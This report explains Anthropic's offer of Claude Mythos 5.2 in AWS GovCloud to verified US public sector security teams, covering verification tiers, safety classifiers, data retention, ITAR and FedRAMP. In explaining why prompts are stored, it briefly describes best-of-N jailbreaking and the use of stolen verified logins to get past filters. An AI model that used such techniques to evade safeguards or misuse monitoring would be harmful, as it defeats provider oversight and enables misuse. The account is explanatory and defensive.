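# Claude Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud for verified US public sector cyber defenders

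## What did Anthropic offer to public sector security teams?

Claude Mythos 5.2 is an AI model that can read large bodies of software, find flaws an attacker could use and draft repairs. Anthropic, the American company that makes it, gives access only to organisations and individuals who apply and pass a check. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix* (2026) that verified security teams in the US public sector could now use Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence, along with two less powerful models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

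The teams reach all three through Amazon Bedrock, a service for running AI models inside Amazon's cloud. They use it in Amazon Web Services (AWS) GovCloud (US), a set of isolated regions for US government and regulated work. Before a team can use Mythos, the owner or administrator of its account must apply to the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), Anthropic's scheme for checking security professionals and reducing the blocks on the models they use.

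Anthropic blocks security work on its own models because a defender's work closely resembles an attacker's, and it runs a scheme to unblock that work for verified defenders.

### Flaws, exploits and filters

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets an attacker do something the owner did not permit. Suppose a benefits office runs a website where claimants look up their payments, and each claimant's page has a number in its web address. If the site never checks that the page belongs to the visitor, anyone who changes the last digit can see a stranger's file. The site can otherwise work normally for years with this flaw.

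An exploit is a method, often a short program, for taking advantage of the flaw. Here it would be a script that tries each number in turn and copies every file. A patch is a change to the code that fixes the flaw, in this case a few lines that check the number in the address against the logged-in user.

Whoever patches a flaw has to understand it about as well as an attacker does. Security people call such knowledge dual use because it serves both attack and defence. The overlap is greatest when a team needs to confirm which suspected flaws are real, since an unconfirmed list is of little use. Often the surest way to confirm a flaw is to write an exploit and run it against a test copy of the system. A defender would then give an AI model nearly the same request as an attacker would.

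The wording of a request doesn't show which of the two sent it. A company can still screen requests with a safety classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) describes one such arrangement, used in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's new general model. When a user asked certain high-risk questions about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed them to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that lacked the reasoning ability to answer them.

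A filter strict enough to stop nearly every attacker will also block a good deal of legitimate work, while a looser one will let some attackers through. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty when it expanded Project Glasswing, the limited-access programme that first gave selected organisations a Mythos model. The company wrote that making safeguards strong and precise enough is "a major challenge" because cybersecurity has both helpful and destructive uses. It added that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had the highly robust safeguards it wanted.

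*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the Anthropic models that anyone can buy as conservative, and says that they "block most cyber work" because of dual use. That sounds broader than the practice described on Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. The page says that an ordinary account is enough for reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging security alerts (deciding which are real and which to deal with first). The safeguards are more likely to block work such as validating an exploit or running an authorised penetration test, a mock attack that the system's owner has approved.

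So the engineer at the benefits office could ask a general model to review the code of the claimants' page and to add the missing check, but would run into trouble when asking for a working script to prove that the hole is real. Verification adds information the filter lacks about who is asking and why, so Anthropic loosens the filter for verified users but does not remove it. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work while it refines the safeguards.

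### One model under two names

Anthropic's strongest model has two names for the same reason. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released together on 9 November 2026, are one underlying model with different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

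The arrangement was about five months old by then. Anthropic began giving the first model in the line, Claude Mythos Preview, to the organisations in Project Glasswing in April 2026, with no public counterpart. In June it put Fable 5 on general sale and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas", so it kept some safeguards, though people sometimes assume Mythos has none. Anthropic continued to pair Fable with Mythos in versions 5.1 and 5.2.

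Verification works differently for Opus and Sonnet, which rank below Fable and Mythos in Anthropic's range. Once verified, a team that already uses Opus 5.5 keeps the same model, and Anthropic relaxes its cyber blocks. There is no separate, restricted version of Opus under another name.

Anthropic lists both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than it charged for version 5.1. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Having the model read ten million tokens of code once would cost $80, not including output. A serious search would cost more because the model reads the same code many times and writes a great deal. An optional fast mode produces text up to two and a half times as quickly and doubles both prices.

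### What was new on 30 November

Anthropic said Claude Mythos 5.2 was the first Mythos model available in AWS GovCloud (US), and that this was the first region where approved customers could use Mythos for work subject to ITAR, the US rules on who may see defence-related technical data. The CVP became available in the region at the same time.

Much of the rest was already available. Mythos had been on Bedrock for months, and AWS (2026) led its weekly roundup of 13 April with Claude Mythos Preview. On 1 September, AWS (2026) announced that Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's top general model at the time, was generally available in the government region. Fable 5.1 corresponds to Mythos 5.1 as Fable 5.2 does to Mythos 5.2. Government customers had therefore been able to run a model of this class for three months, with the public safeguards in place.

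Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 were also in GovCloud before the announcement, according to two press accounts of it. These are *Anthropic网安模型进入美政府云，机构称已查出12.9万漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and *Anthropic資安AI登陸AWS政府雲 首度支援美軍規機密工作* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Both cover the same event, so they don't independently confirm each other, but an earlier article supports them. On 6 October, the Korean reporter 송 (2026), in *AWS GovCloud서 클로드 코드 쓴다…오푸스·소넷 5.5로 ITAR 업무 길 열려*, covered a guide that AWS had published the day before. The guide explained how to run Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in GovCloud with those two models, for uses including ITAR work. The ITAR first of 30 November is therefore a first only for Mythos, since other Claude models were available for ITAR work at least eight weeks earlier.

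For Opus and Sonnet, the announcement changed only what verified teams may use them for. With Mythos 5.2, those teams get a newer model as well as the reduced blocks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 catches more vulnerabilities than its earlier models and is better at reproducing and fixing them. Reproducing a flaw means triggering it on demand, and an ordinary account is likely to be blocked when it tries. An agency that had found Fable 5.1 useful for writing secure code but useless for testing its own defences would notice the difference when reproducing flaws.

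### The need, and who vouches for it

Anthropic justifies the offer partly by saying that agencies must protect essential services from disruption, including benefit payments, emergency response and public health. It also argues that a team that checks its code one service at a time can miss serious vulnerabilities, because some arise only from the way systems connect.

Security teams worry about exploit chains, in which several weaknesses that are minor alone together give an attacker serious access. At the benefits office, for example, the help page might reveal which staff usernames exist, the login page might allow unlimited password guesses, and a clerk's old account might still be able to change where payments go. If a different team owned each part, each could reasonably mark its own weakness as low priority, while an attacker who combined all three could redirect people's money. A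 model that can read all of the code at once has a better chance of finding the connection, at least in principle. A team that knows about the chain also knows what to fix first, and fixing any one of the weaknesses may be enough to stop the attack.

On 8 October, before making this offer, Anthropic (2026) launched the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a long-term programme to help defenders. Its work on critical infrastructure included protecting government systems. Anthropic argued that state-sponsored adversaries had spent years gaining footholds in exposed systems so that they could disrupt them, while defenders of critical infrastructure were severely short of resources. It also judged that cyber risk had not fallen far enough, even though partners in Project Glasswing had uncovered many vulnerabilities.

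The offer's main promise is to find more flaws, but if a public health department has two people to confirm reports and install patches, more reports may mostly add to their backlog. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic calls the checking of vulnerabilities a new bottleneck and advises IT leaders to add people for validation and repair as they speed up discovery. An agency with a fixed budget may find that advice hard to follow.

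Alex Martinez, who directs global government solutions architecture at AWS, says in the announcement that government security teams want "frontier AI for cyber defense without giving up the controls their missions require". Martinez presents Mythos in GovCloud as a way for them to find and fix problems faster on infrastructure that US citizens operate. This account of what teams want is plausible, and it fits the order of events, since Amazon had been adding Claude models to the region all autumn. However, Martinez works for the company selling the service and doesn't name any of the customers.

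The other outside commenter is Brad Medairy, president of national cybersecurity at the contractor Booz Allen, who argues that the government needs cyber models to harden its systems ahead of fast-changing threats. Booz Allen had used a Mythos model in the earlier limited-access programme, so Medairy speaks from experience but is not a neutral source. As evidence of results, Anthropic cites the same programme, in which some participants reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. 凤凰网 notes that the participants checked this count themselves.

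### What an agency would still have to ask

凤凰网 and 商傳媒 both describe the terms of the offer, but neither names an agency that has signed up, gives a number of teams or users, or quotes a price for the government region. Anthropic's list price is the closest guide to cost. It is also unclear who counts as "public sector". Anthropic invites applications from government teams in general on its help page, and a city's security office would have to find out whether it qualifies on the same terms as a federal department.

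The two outlets describe human approval differently. 商傳媒 reports that a security worker who knows the system must approve any repair before it goes ahead. 凤凰网 reports Anthropic as saying that security staff remain responsible for interpreting results, assessing risk and approving fixes, which could equally describe a recommended practice or a technical restriction. An agency that lets the model act on live systems would want to know which applies.

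It is unclear whether a newly approved team can start at once. Both outlets report that an agency must meet further conditions beyond the CVP to get Mythos, but neither specifies them. One may be Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a planned arrangement that lets eligible customers keep the data for misuse monitoring in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's help page says that CVP access through Amazon Bedrock requires EFS "once it's available". The page lists Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic has revised it since 9 November, but it may not reflect the company's 30 November announcement that verified teams can use the models through Bedrock now. Alternatively, GovCloud may have an exception, or some agencies may have early access to EFS. A team should ask Anthropic or AWS which rule applies to its account before planning any work around Mythos.

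## What does running the model in AWS GovCloud change?

GovCloud changes where Mythos 5.2 runs and who maintains the machines, and therefore which data an agency can lawfully give the model. Nothing in the offer suggests that the model differs from the version approved customers use elsewhere.

### A separate part of Amazon's cloud

Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. AWS opened GovCloud in 2011, according to AWS's *Accelerating government innovation*, and built it to meet US government security rules. It now has two regions, one in the western US and one in the east. Both are physically and logically isolated from the rest of Amazon's cloud, and a login for an ordinary AWS account does not work there.

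An agency therefore needs a GovCloud account as well as an ordinary AWS account, and AWS links the two. AWS (2026) described the setup steps in July for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. An administrator first accepts the model's licence in the ordinary account, because AWS does not offer that step in GovCloud. An administrator of the GovCloud account then switches the model on. Mythos 5.2 probably requires the same steps, plus Anthropic's verification.

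AWS opens GovCloud accounts only for US organisations and individuals, and a US citizen or permanent resident must control the account's master login. Both agencies and private companies can qualify. The account holder decides who gets the other logins, and AWS does not check those users' nationality.

US citizens run the region day to day, 凤凰网 reports. Support engineers may see some of a customer's data when they investigate a fault. In June 2026, AWS made round-the-clock support from US citizens based in the United States the default for every GovCloud customer (AWS, 2026).

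### One request, from the repository to the model and back

Suppose the benefits office keeps the code for its claimants' website in a repository, which stores the files and every past change to them. An engineer wants Mythos to look for missing access checks. A program in the agency's GovCloud account, such as Claude Code, reads the relevant files and sends them to Bedrock with the engineer's instructions. The agency controls this stage by choosing which repositories the program can read and which staff logins can call the model.

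The request travels encrypted to a Bedrock address called bedrock-runtime. Bedrock rejects it unless the login has permission to use the model and the account's settings meet the model's rules on storing data. If both checks pass, Bedrock sends the request to a copy of the model. With Opus 4.8, AWS requires GovCloud customers to use a setting that can route requests to either of GovCloud's two regions, so a machine in the east may process code from an account in the west, but the code stays inside GovCloud.

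AWS runs its copies of each company's models in a dedicated account. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that the model's maker cannot access that account and that the traffic stays on Amazon's network. Anthropic trains the model, builds its safeguards and decides which customers to approve, but it does not run the machines that process the agency's code.

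Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states more explicitly that Anthropic staff have no access to the machines that run the models behind bedrock-mantle, a different Bedrock address. Amazon serves Mythos 5.2 only on bedrock-runtime, so that statement does not strictly apply to it. AWS describes Opus 4.8 on bedrock-runtime in GovCloud as having "zero operator access", which means that Amazon's own operators cannot look inside the machines. It would be surprising if Mythos had weaker protection, but an agency that depends on this point should get written confirmation.

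AWS makes an exception for misuse monitoring. AWS's *Data retention* lists Fable 5.2 among the models whose requests and answers AWS keeps for up to 30 days and may review, without sharing them with Anthropic. It does not mention Mythos 5.2, although the underlying model is the same. The terms for this class of model were looser in June, when AWS launched Fable 5 and warned customers that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary once they agreed to retention. That would have been hard to reconcile with a region meant for export-controlled data.

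The model returns its answer to the agency's program as text. The answer might contain a list of suspected flaws and a draft patch, or a request to open another file or run a test. The program carries out any such request with whatever permissions the agency has given it. The agency's systems, not Bedrock, install any patch on the live website.

### ITAR, FedRAMP High and the Impact Levels

ITAR, FedRAMP High and the Defense Department's Impact Levels each deal with a different question, though vendors often list them together as if they were grades on one scale.

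ITAR, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, controls who may receive US defence technology. It covers weapons, military equipment and some space systems, along with their "technical data", which includes directly related software and the information needed to design, build, operate or repair such items. Under ITAR, showing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, though US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. The government issues no ITAR certificate for cloud services, so whoever holds the data must make sure that nobody exports it without permission.

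FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, checks the security of cloud services that federal agencies want to use. Before choosing a service, an agency rates its own system as low, moderate or high impact. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that the rating depends on the harm the agency would suffer if the system's information leaked, was altered or became unavailable. The worst of these three harms sets the overall rating. For example, leaking a public table of benefit rates would do no harm, but a payment system might still rate as high because of the harm an attacker could do by altering it. FedRAMP High is the standard for cloud services that host high-impact systems.

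In a list updated on 11 November 2026, AWS gives Bedrock's FedRAMP status in GovCloud as "Class D (formerly High baseline)". Class D and the High baseline are not quite equivalent. FedRAMP tells agencies that a class describes how much evidence a provider supplies about its service, not how secure the service is. FedRAMP presumes that a Class D service is adequate for most agency systems, but leaves the agency to decide whether it suits a particular use.

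The Defense Department uses its own Impact Levels to decide which of its data a cloud service may hold. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that information and unclassified national security systems. Secret data require Level 6.

A service can meet one of these requirements but not another. For example, Claude for Government, an application that Anthropic sells to federal, state and local agencies, has FedRAMP High authorisation. But Anthropic's *Claude for government* says that the application is not a Level 5 environment, and directs customers with ITAR data to Bedrock in GovCloud.

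### Which approvals does Mythos 5.2 have?

Anthropic points out that FedRAMP authorisations and Impact Levels apply to cloud services, not to the models that run inside them. Bedrock's FedRAMP certification covers the environment the models run in, including encryption, access controls and monitoring.

Anthropic also says that AWS authorises each Claude model in GovCloud separately, so Bedrock's certification does not automatically extend to every model in the region. AWS has named the approved models from the start. On 23 May 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and Claude 3 Haiku, along with two Llama models from Meta. Amazon was the first cloud provider to get these approvals for Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was eleven months old by then, and in June Anthropic said only that newer models "may be added in the future".

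Newer models have since arrived in the region much faster, often without any mention of approval. AWS (2025) added Claude Sonnet 4.5 to both regions on 10 November 2025. In late June 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that those models had FedRAMP High and Level 4 and 5 approval in GovCloud. Within days of that announcement, AWS said only that Opus 4.8 was now available there. A month later, AWSInsider's *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 Becomes Available in AWS GovCloud* (2026) likewise reported only that Sonnet 5 was available.

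| Claude model | Available in GovCloud | Public notice of FedRAMP High and Level 4/5 approval in Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet v1 and 3 Haiku | by May 2025 | Yes, 23 May 2025 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10 November 2025 | Unclear |
| Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | None known |
| Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | None known |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | None known |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | by early October 2026 | None known |
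| Mythos 5.2 | 30 November 2026 | None known |

Sonnet 4.5's FedRAMP approval in GovCloud is unclear. In May 2026, the model appeared on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models*, which lists FedRAMP status by model. That list has separate columns for the ordinary US regions and GovCloud, so being listed does not prove that a model is approved in GovCloud. At that time, the list included no Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation.

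Mythos 5.2 may already have been approved without an announcement, or may be approved soon. Anthropic's summary table marks "Claude in Amazon Bedrock" as covered for both FedRAMP High and Level 5, without distinguishing between models. AWS also treats the generally available features of a certified service as in scope unless it excludes them, and has them tested at the next assessment. It is doubtful that Mythos 5.2 counts as generally available, because only approved customers can use it. An agency that needs either approval should check whether AWS's current list names Mythos 5.2. If it doesn't, the agency may still be able to use the model, but its own officials would have to justify the decision with less outside evidence.

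FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) quotes Teresa Carlson, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, as saying in September that "any agency that requires FedRAMP High can use it". She was talking about Claude for Government, which staff use through a desktop app with chat and Claude Code. The product runs inside a FedRAMP High environment that belongs to the software company Palantir, and FedRAMP lists it under Palantir's name. Approval of that environment does not carry over to Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, still less to Mythos 5.2.

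### A contractor with export-controlled code

The November announcement makes the clearest practical difference for work covered by ITAR. For example, a small company that writes guidance software for an ITAR-covered rocket might want Mythos to search its source code for flaws. That code counts as technical data.

Sending the code to an ordinary cloud service could break the law. The service might process it abroad, which could be an unlicensed export. For many Claude models, Bedrock has a global setting that can route a request to any available region, including Cape Town and São Paulo. If the company chose a US region, the code would stay in the country, but a foreign engineer working for the cloud provider might still be able to see it, and that could also be an unlicensed export.

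Encryption does not remove the problem. ITAR exempts unclassified data that stay encrypted from sender to intended recipient, but the service has to decrypt the code before the model can search it. In GovCloud, the decrypted code stays on machines in the United States that US citizens operate. The company can rely on this whether or not Mythos 5.2 has FedRAMP approval.

The company still has to work out which of its files ITAR covers, because AWS leaves customers to determine the nature of their data. It also has to control who can log in. If an employee who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident opened the model's report in GovCloud, the company itself might have made an illegal export.

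A report describing how to make the guidance software fail is probably technical data itself, so the company should not paste it into an ordinary chatbot or email it to an overseas supplier. The company should not put anything controlled in the linked ordinary account either, because that account is also outside the boundary.

AWS forbids customers to put export-controlled data in the settings of a Bedrock model evaluation, a job that tests how well a model performs. Those settings include storage names and tags, which are easy to overlook, so an engineer should not name a storage folder after a secret component. AWS may also move some descriptive information about customised models and reserved capacity out of the region, but only when the customer asks it to investigate a problem. AWS says all other Bedrock data stay in GovCloud.

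Anthropic says that the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk restricts the use of Claude as a direct part of defence contracts, so even a careful company may find its most sensitive work excluded. Guidance code for a civilian space customer could qualify for Mythos when similar code for a Pentagon missile would not. Since so much ITAR work is for the Pentagon, this may considerably reduce the number of contractors who benefit.

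### Government work that remains outside

GovCloud handles unclassified work only. Amazon runs separate regions for Secret and Top Secret data, and some Claude models are already available there through Bedrock. Anthropic also offers Claude Gov models for classified national security work. Carlson said in September that Mythos and Opus would be available "on the high side", the usual term for classified networks. The November offer does not cover those networks, so a team that defends one cannot use its GovCloud access there.

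Some unclassified systems cannot reach the model either. An isolated network cannot call Bedrock, so the team would need permission to copy the code into GovCloud before the model could analyze it. An agency on Google's cloud can use other Claude models there at FedRAMP High, but Anthropic does not recommend that service for ITAR data and says it is not a Level 5 environment.

Police records and federal tax information are subject to additional rules. Anthropic says agencies with such data typically use Bedrock in GovCloud, Google's service or Claude for Government, in an environment their own security team has approved. A state tax office would need that approval before using Mythos on real taxpayer records, though it could perhaps start with the code alone.

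## How does a public sector team get approved, and what may it then do?

Until October 2026, Anthropic ran Project Glasswing and the CVP separately. Glasswing gave its members a Mythos model, while the original CVP reduced the blocks only on Opus and Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October, Anthropic merged them into one CVP with three access tiers. Every tier includes Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, but the tiers differ in which tasks the filters allow.

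### The three tiers

Most public sector teams would need only the lowest tier, Defense Access. The other two tiers are for red teams, which attack an organisation's systems with permission to test whether a real attacker could get in. Anthropic's terms in early December 2026 were as follows.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing attack tools and exploits | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
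| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Required security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026: phishing-resistant authentication and no long-lived API keys | Phishing-resistant authentication, API keys replaced at least every seven days, company-domain accounts, organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same as Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
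| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand | No set target; longer than Red Team Access |

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password. If the second proof is a six-digit code, a fake login page can collect it and pass it to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a hardware security key, works only with the real site's address, so the fake page collects nothing usable. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify itself. Anyone who copies the key can use the model in the owner's name until the key expires.

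These controls matter because someone who stole a verified user's login would get the reduced blocks without passing any check. Applicants attest that they have the controls. Anthropic also keeps a verified workspace on its own developer platform inactive until certain settings meet the requirements, but it is unclear whether anything similar happens on Bedrock.

Anthropic's instructions on API keys are inconsistent. The requirements for the two upper tiers allow keys if the team replaces them every seven days, but the setup steps for the developer platform require those teams to turn keys off. A red team that works without keys will satisfy both.

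The boundary between Defense Access and Red Team Access may also cause trouble. Defense Access, the lower tier, covers validating a vulnerability, while developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, but validation often involves writing an exploit. Anthropic doesn't say exactly where validation ends and exploit development begins. With Defense Access, the engineer at the benefits office should be able to get a script that opens one test claimant's file to prove that the access check is missing. A request for a polished tool that breaks into the whole system and hides its tracks would probably need Red Team Access.

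Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure, so running an essential service does not by itself entitle an agency to the top tier, Specialized Access. Anthropic reserves that tier for high-risk attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks.

In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Its general Usage Policy still applies. The CVP changes only the cyber safeguards, so a public health department that joins to protect its computers gets no extra help with biology research.

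### What a government red team has to prove

Anthropic asks a government red team for its name, its lead's name, and its approximate headcount. The agency must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide one piece of evidence that the team can do the work. This evidence can be members' offensive security certifications, public work such as research or conference talks, or an internal test report with the sensitive parts removed.

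A company's in-house red team must supply all of this plus proof of a wider security programme, such as a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. Anthropic doesn't ask government teams for that proof. Certifications may be the easiest evidence for these teams to provide, since many agencies would hesitate to send a vendor even a redacted account of how their systems failed a test. Anthropic also prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

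The agency can give access only to people on the team it named. If it hires outside testers, the testing firm should apply separately.

For Specialized Access, an applicant must show that it is authorised to test the systems and describe the work that Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic reviews each of these applications in depth "in collaboration with the US government". It names no agency and doesn't explain whether the government gives advice or can veto an applicant. A federal body could therefore have some say over which tools a state-owned power company uses to test its own grid. While an applicant waits for a decision, Anthropic will give it any lower tier it qualifies for.

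### From application to a working model

A team that uses Claude through Bedrock applies in the Verification Portal on Anthropic's website. An owner or administrator of the agency's account submits one application for the whole organisation.

1. The administrator creates a free Anthropic account, using the agency's own email domain, and signs in to the portal.
2. The administrator enters the agency's 12-digit AWS account number and creates a "verification role" in that account with a link or command from the portal. This shows Anthropic that the applicant controls the account.
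3. The administrator chooses business verification, which covers government teams, and supplies the agency's legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic also checks the administrator's identity with an official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie.
4. The administrator chooses a tier, describes the team's security work, attests to the controls, accepts the terms and submits the application.
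5. Once Anthropic approves the application, the administrator returns to the portal and switches on the tier for the linked AWS account.
6. Access to Mythos follows about five business days after approval. An agency with a committed contract with Anthropic must first fill in a short form and accept a private offer in AWS's online marketplace.

Approval takes effect on Bedrock only after the administrator completes the fifth step. Anthropic recommends keeping each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account, as with any privileged access. An agency could set up a separate AWS account for verified security work so that its ordinary programmers don't get the reduced blocks by accident.

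A GovCloud customer has two AWS accounts, and Anthropic's general instructions don't cover this case. The agency presumably links the GovCloud account, since the team will use the model there, but it should check before applying because it can't edit or cancel a submitted application.

### A state benefits agency in December

Suppose the benefits office belongs to a state agency, and the agency's administrator applies for Defense Access on Monday 7 December 2026. If Anthropic meets its two-day target, approval comes around Wednesday 9 December. The administrator then switches on the tier, and the security team can use Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with fewer blocks. Mythos 5.2 arrives around Wednesday 16 December.

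Anthropic's stricter sign-in rules start on Tuesday 15 December, the day before. The agency could join with ordinary multi-factor authentication and weekly API keys, but those arrangements would last less than a week and end before anyone had used Mythos. It makes more sense to meet the new rules from the start.

If staff still sign in with codes sent to their phones, the agency has about a week to give them security keys or an equivalent. Everyone it adds must meet the tier's requirements, so it could start with the three or four people who will use the model most and add others later without a new application.

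The agency also has to find any programs that use long-lived keys, such as a script that sends new code to the model each night using a key saved in its settings. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which the program proves its identity to the system it runs on and receives a temporary credential. The agency should also look for Bedrock's own API keys. Anthropic describes the rule in one place as a ban on "static or long-lived" keys and in another as a ban on all API keys, so replacing a yearly key with a weekly one may not be enough.

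Once the tier is on, the team can ask Mythos to confirm the missing access check on a test copy of the claimants' website, take apart a suspicious program from a clerk's laptop, or write a rule that raises an alarm when one visitor opens hundreds of claim numbers in a row. A full mock attack on the agency would still require Red Team Access.

The two-day target applies only if the agency is eligible to use the CVP through Bedrock, which depends on how the agency stores its data.

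### Why Anthropic wants prompts and answers stored

Anthropic requires everyone in the CVP to accept data retention unless they have an exemption. For Mythos 5.2, retention would apply even without the CVP rule, because on 9 November Anthropic added the model to its *Covered Models*, a list of models whose prompts and answers it wants kept for at least 30 days on every platform. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are not on the list, so a team that used them without data retention may have to accept retention when it joins the CVP.

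Data is stored because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the filter. Each failed attempt may look like an odd but harmless question, so an automated system is much more likely to recognise the attack if it can compare them.

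Stolen logins create a similar problem. If a criminal used the benefits office's verified account, each request might look like normal security work, but a week of them might show a sudden interest in another state's payment system. Storing requests is probably more important for verified teams than for ordinary customers, because the filters block fewer of verified teams' requests.

When Anthropic holds the data, its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

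Even so, an agency has good reason to worry about its prompts being stored. A month of prompts from its security team could amount to a list of unfixed flaws, with instructions for reproducing them.

### The problem with Bedrock

In June 2026, customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, with human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS now keeps this data and does any human review itself.

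By default, the CVP requires that a person can review warnings from automated monitoring. Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't support this yet. This seems to conflict with AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, which states that AWS staff may review traffic that its classifiers flag on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. That review may not meet the CVP's requirements, or Anthropic's explanation may be out of date.

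For now, Anthropic accepts Bedrock customers into the CVP only if they are exempt from data retention, even though the programme otherwise requires it. This is probably because Bedrock cannot provide the usual combination of data retention and human review, so Anthropic admits only customers it has already excused from that requirement.

Under the exemption, called zero data retention (ZDR), AWS processes the request and returns the answer without writing either to lasting storage. The real-time filters still operate and the Usage Policy still applies. ZDR protects the agency's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from later comparing a month of requests, which is the kind of detection Anthropic introduced storage for.

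AWS decides on zero data retention (ZDR) separately for each account and model, in coordination with the model's maker. For Claude models that normally require storage, it grants ZDR to customers who are eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic intends ZDR as a stopgap for these customers until EFS is ready. In October, AWS said that ZDR for Fable 5 and 5.1 would end on 31 December 2026, after which it would store all traffic to those models for up to 30 days. Mythos 5.2 didn't exist then, so its date may be different, but an agency that joins in December should ask whether ZDR will continue in January.

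EFS is meant to restore the monitoring while keeping the stored data under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of prompts and answers for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber weapons. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the warnings go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them, and that no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

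An agency whose staff are already cleared to see its sensitive data may much prefer this to review by a vendor. But the agency would be investigating its own employees, and a warning sent to its security team might achieve little if the person misusing the model ran that team.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers that store the data themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Anthropic planned to introduce EFS in phases and make it broadly available in autumn 2026. On 2 December, its help page still described EFS as upcoming. Customers can register their interest, but Anthropic's request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that completing it does not guarantee access.

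### Which terms apply in GovCloud?

Anthropic's help page still included the Bedrock restriction on 2 December, two days after Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) described the CVP as "now available" in GovCloud.

Both statements can be true, because an agency eligible for EFS may be able to get ZDR now and join the CVP immediately, while an agency without an exemption has to wait. That would also explain the extra conditions in the press reports, although 商傳媒 describes them as further security checks, which doesn't sound like a rule about storage.

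Anthropic and AWS may instead have agreed separate terms for GovCloud. AWS's September list of how Bedrock differs in GovCloud included no special retention rule, but the list predates the offer. The first explanation is more likely because it doesn't depend on an unpublished exception, though neither company has confirmed it.

An agency can ask its AWS account team whether it is eligible for EFS and whether AWS will allow ZDR for Mythos 5.2 in its GovCloud account. If AWS agrees, the administrator still has to check the storage setting in GovCloud, because AWS applies the setting separately in each region and a choice made in another region does not carry over.

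### Grounds for refusal

In October, Anthropic listed reasons it might refuse an applicant. It had built the programme for defence, so an organisation whose main business was something else might not qualify. It also had to be able to confirm who the applicant was and what it did. It considered the laws the applicant operated under and the risk that someone might divert the model's capabilities or compel the applicant to give access. Higher tiers had stricter requirements.

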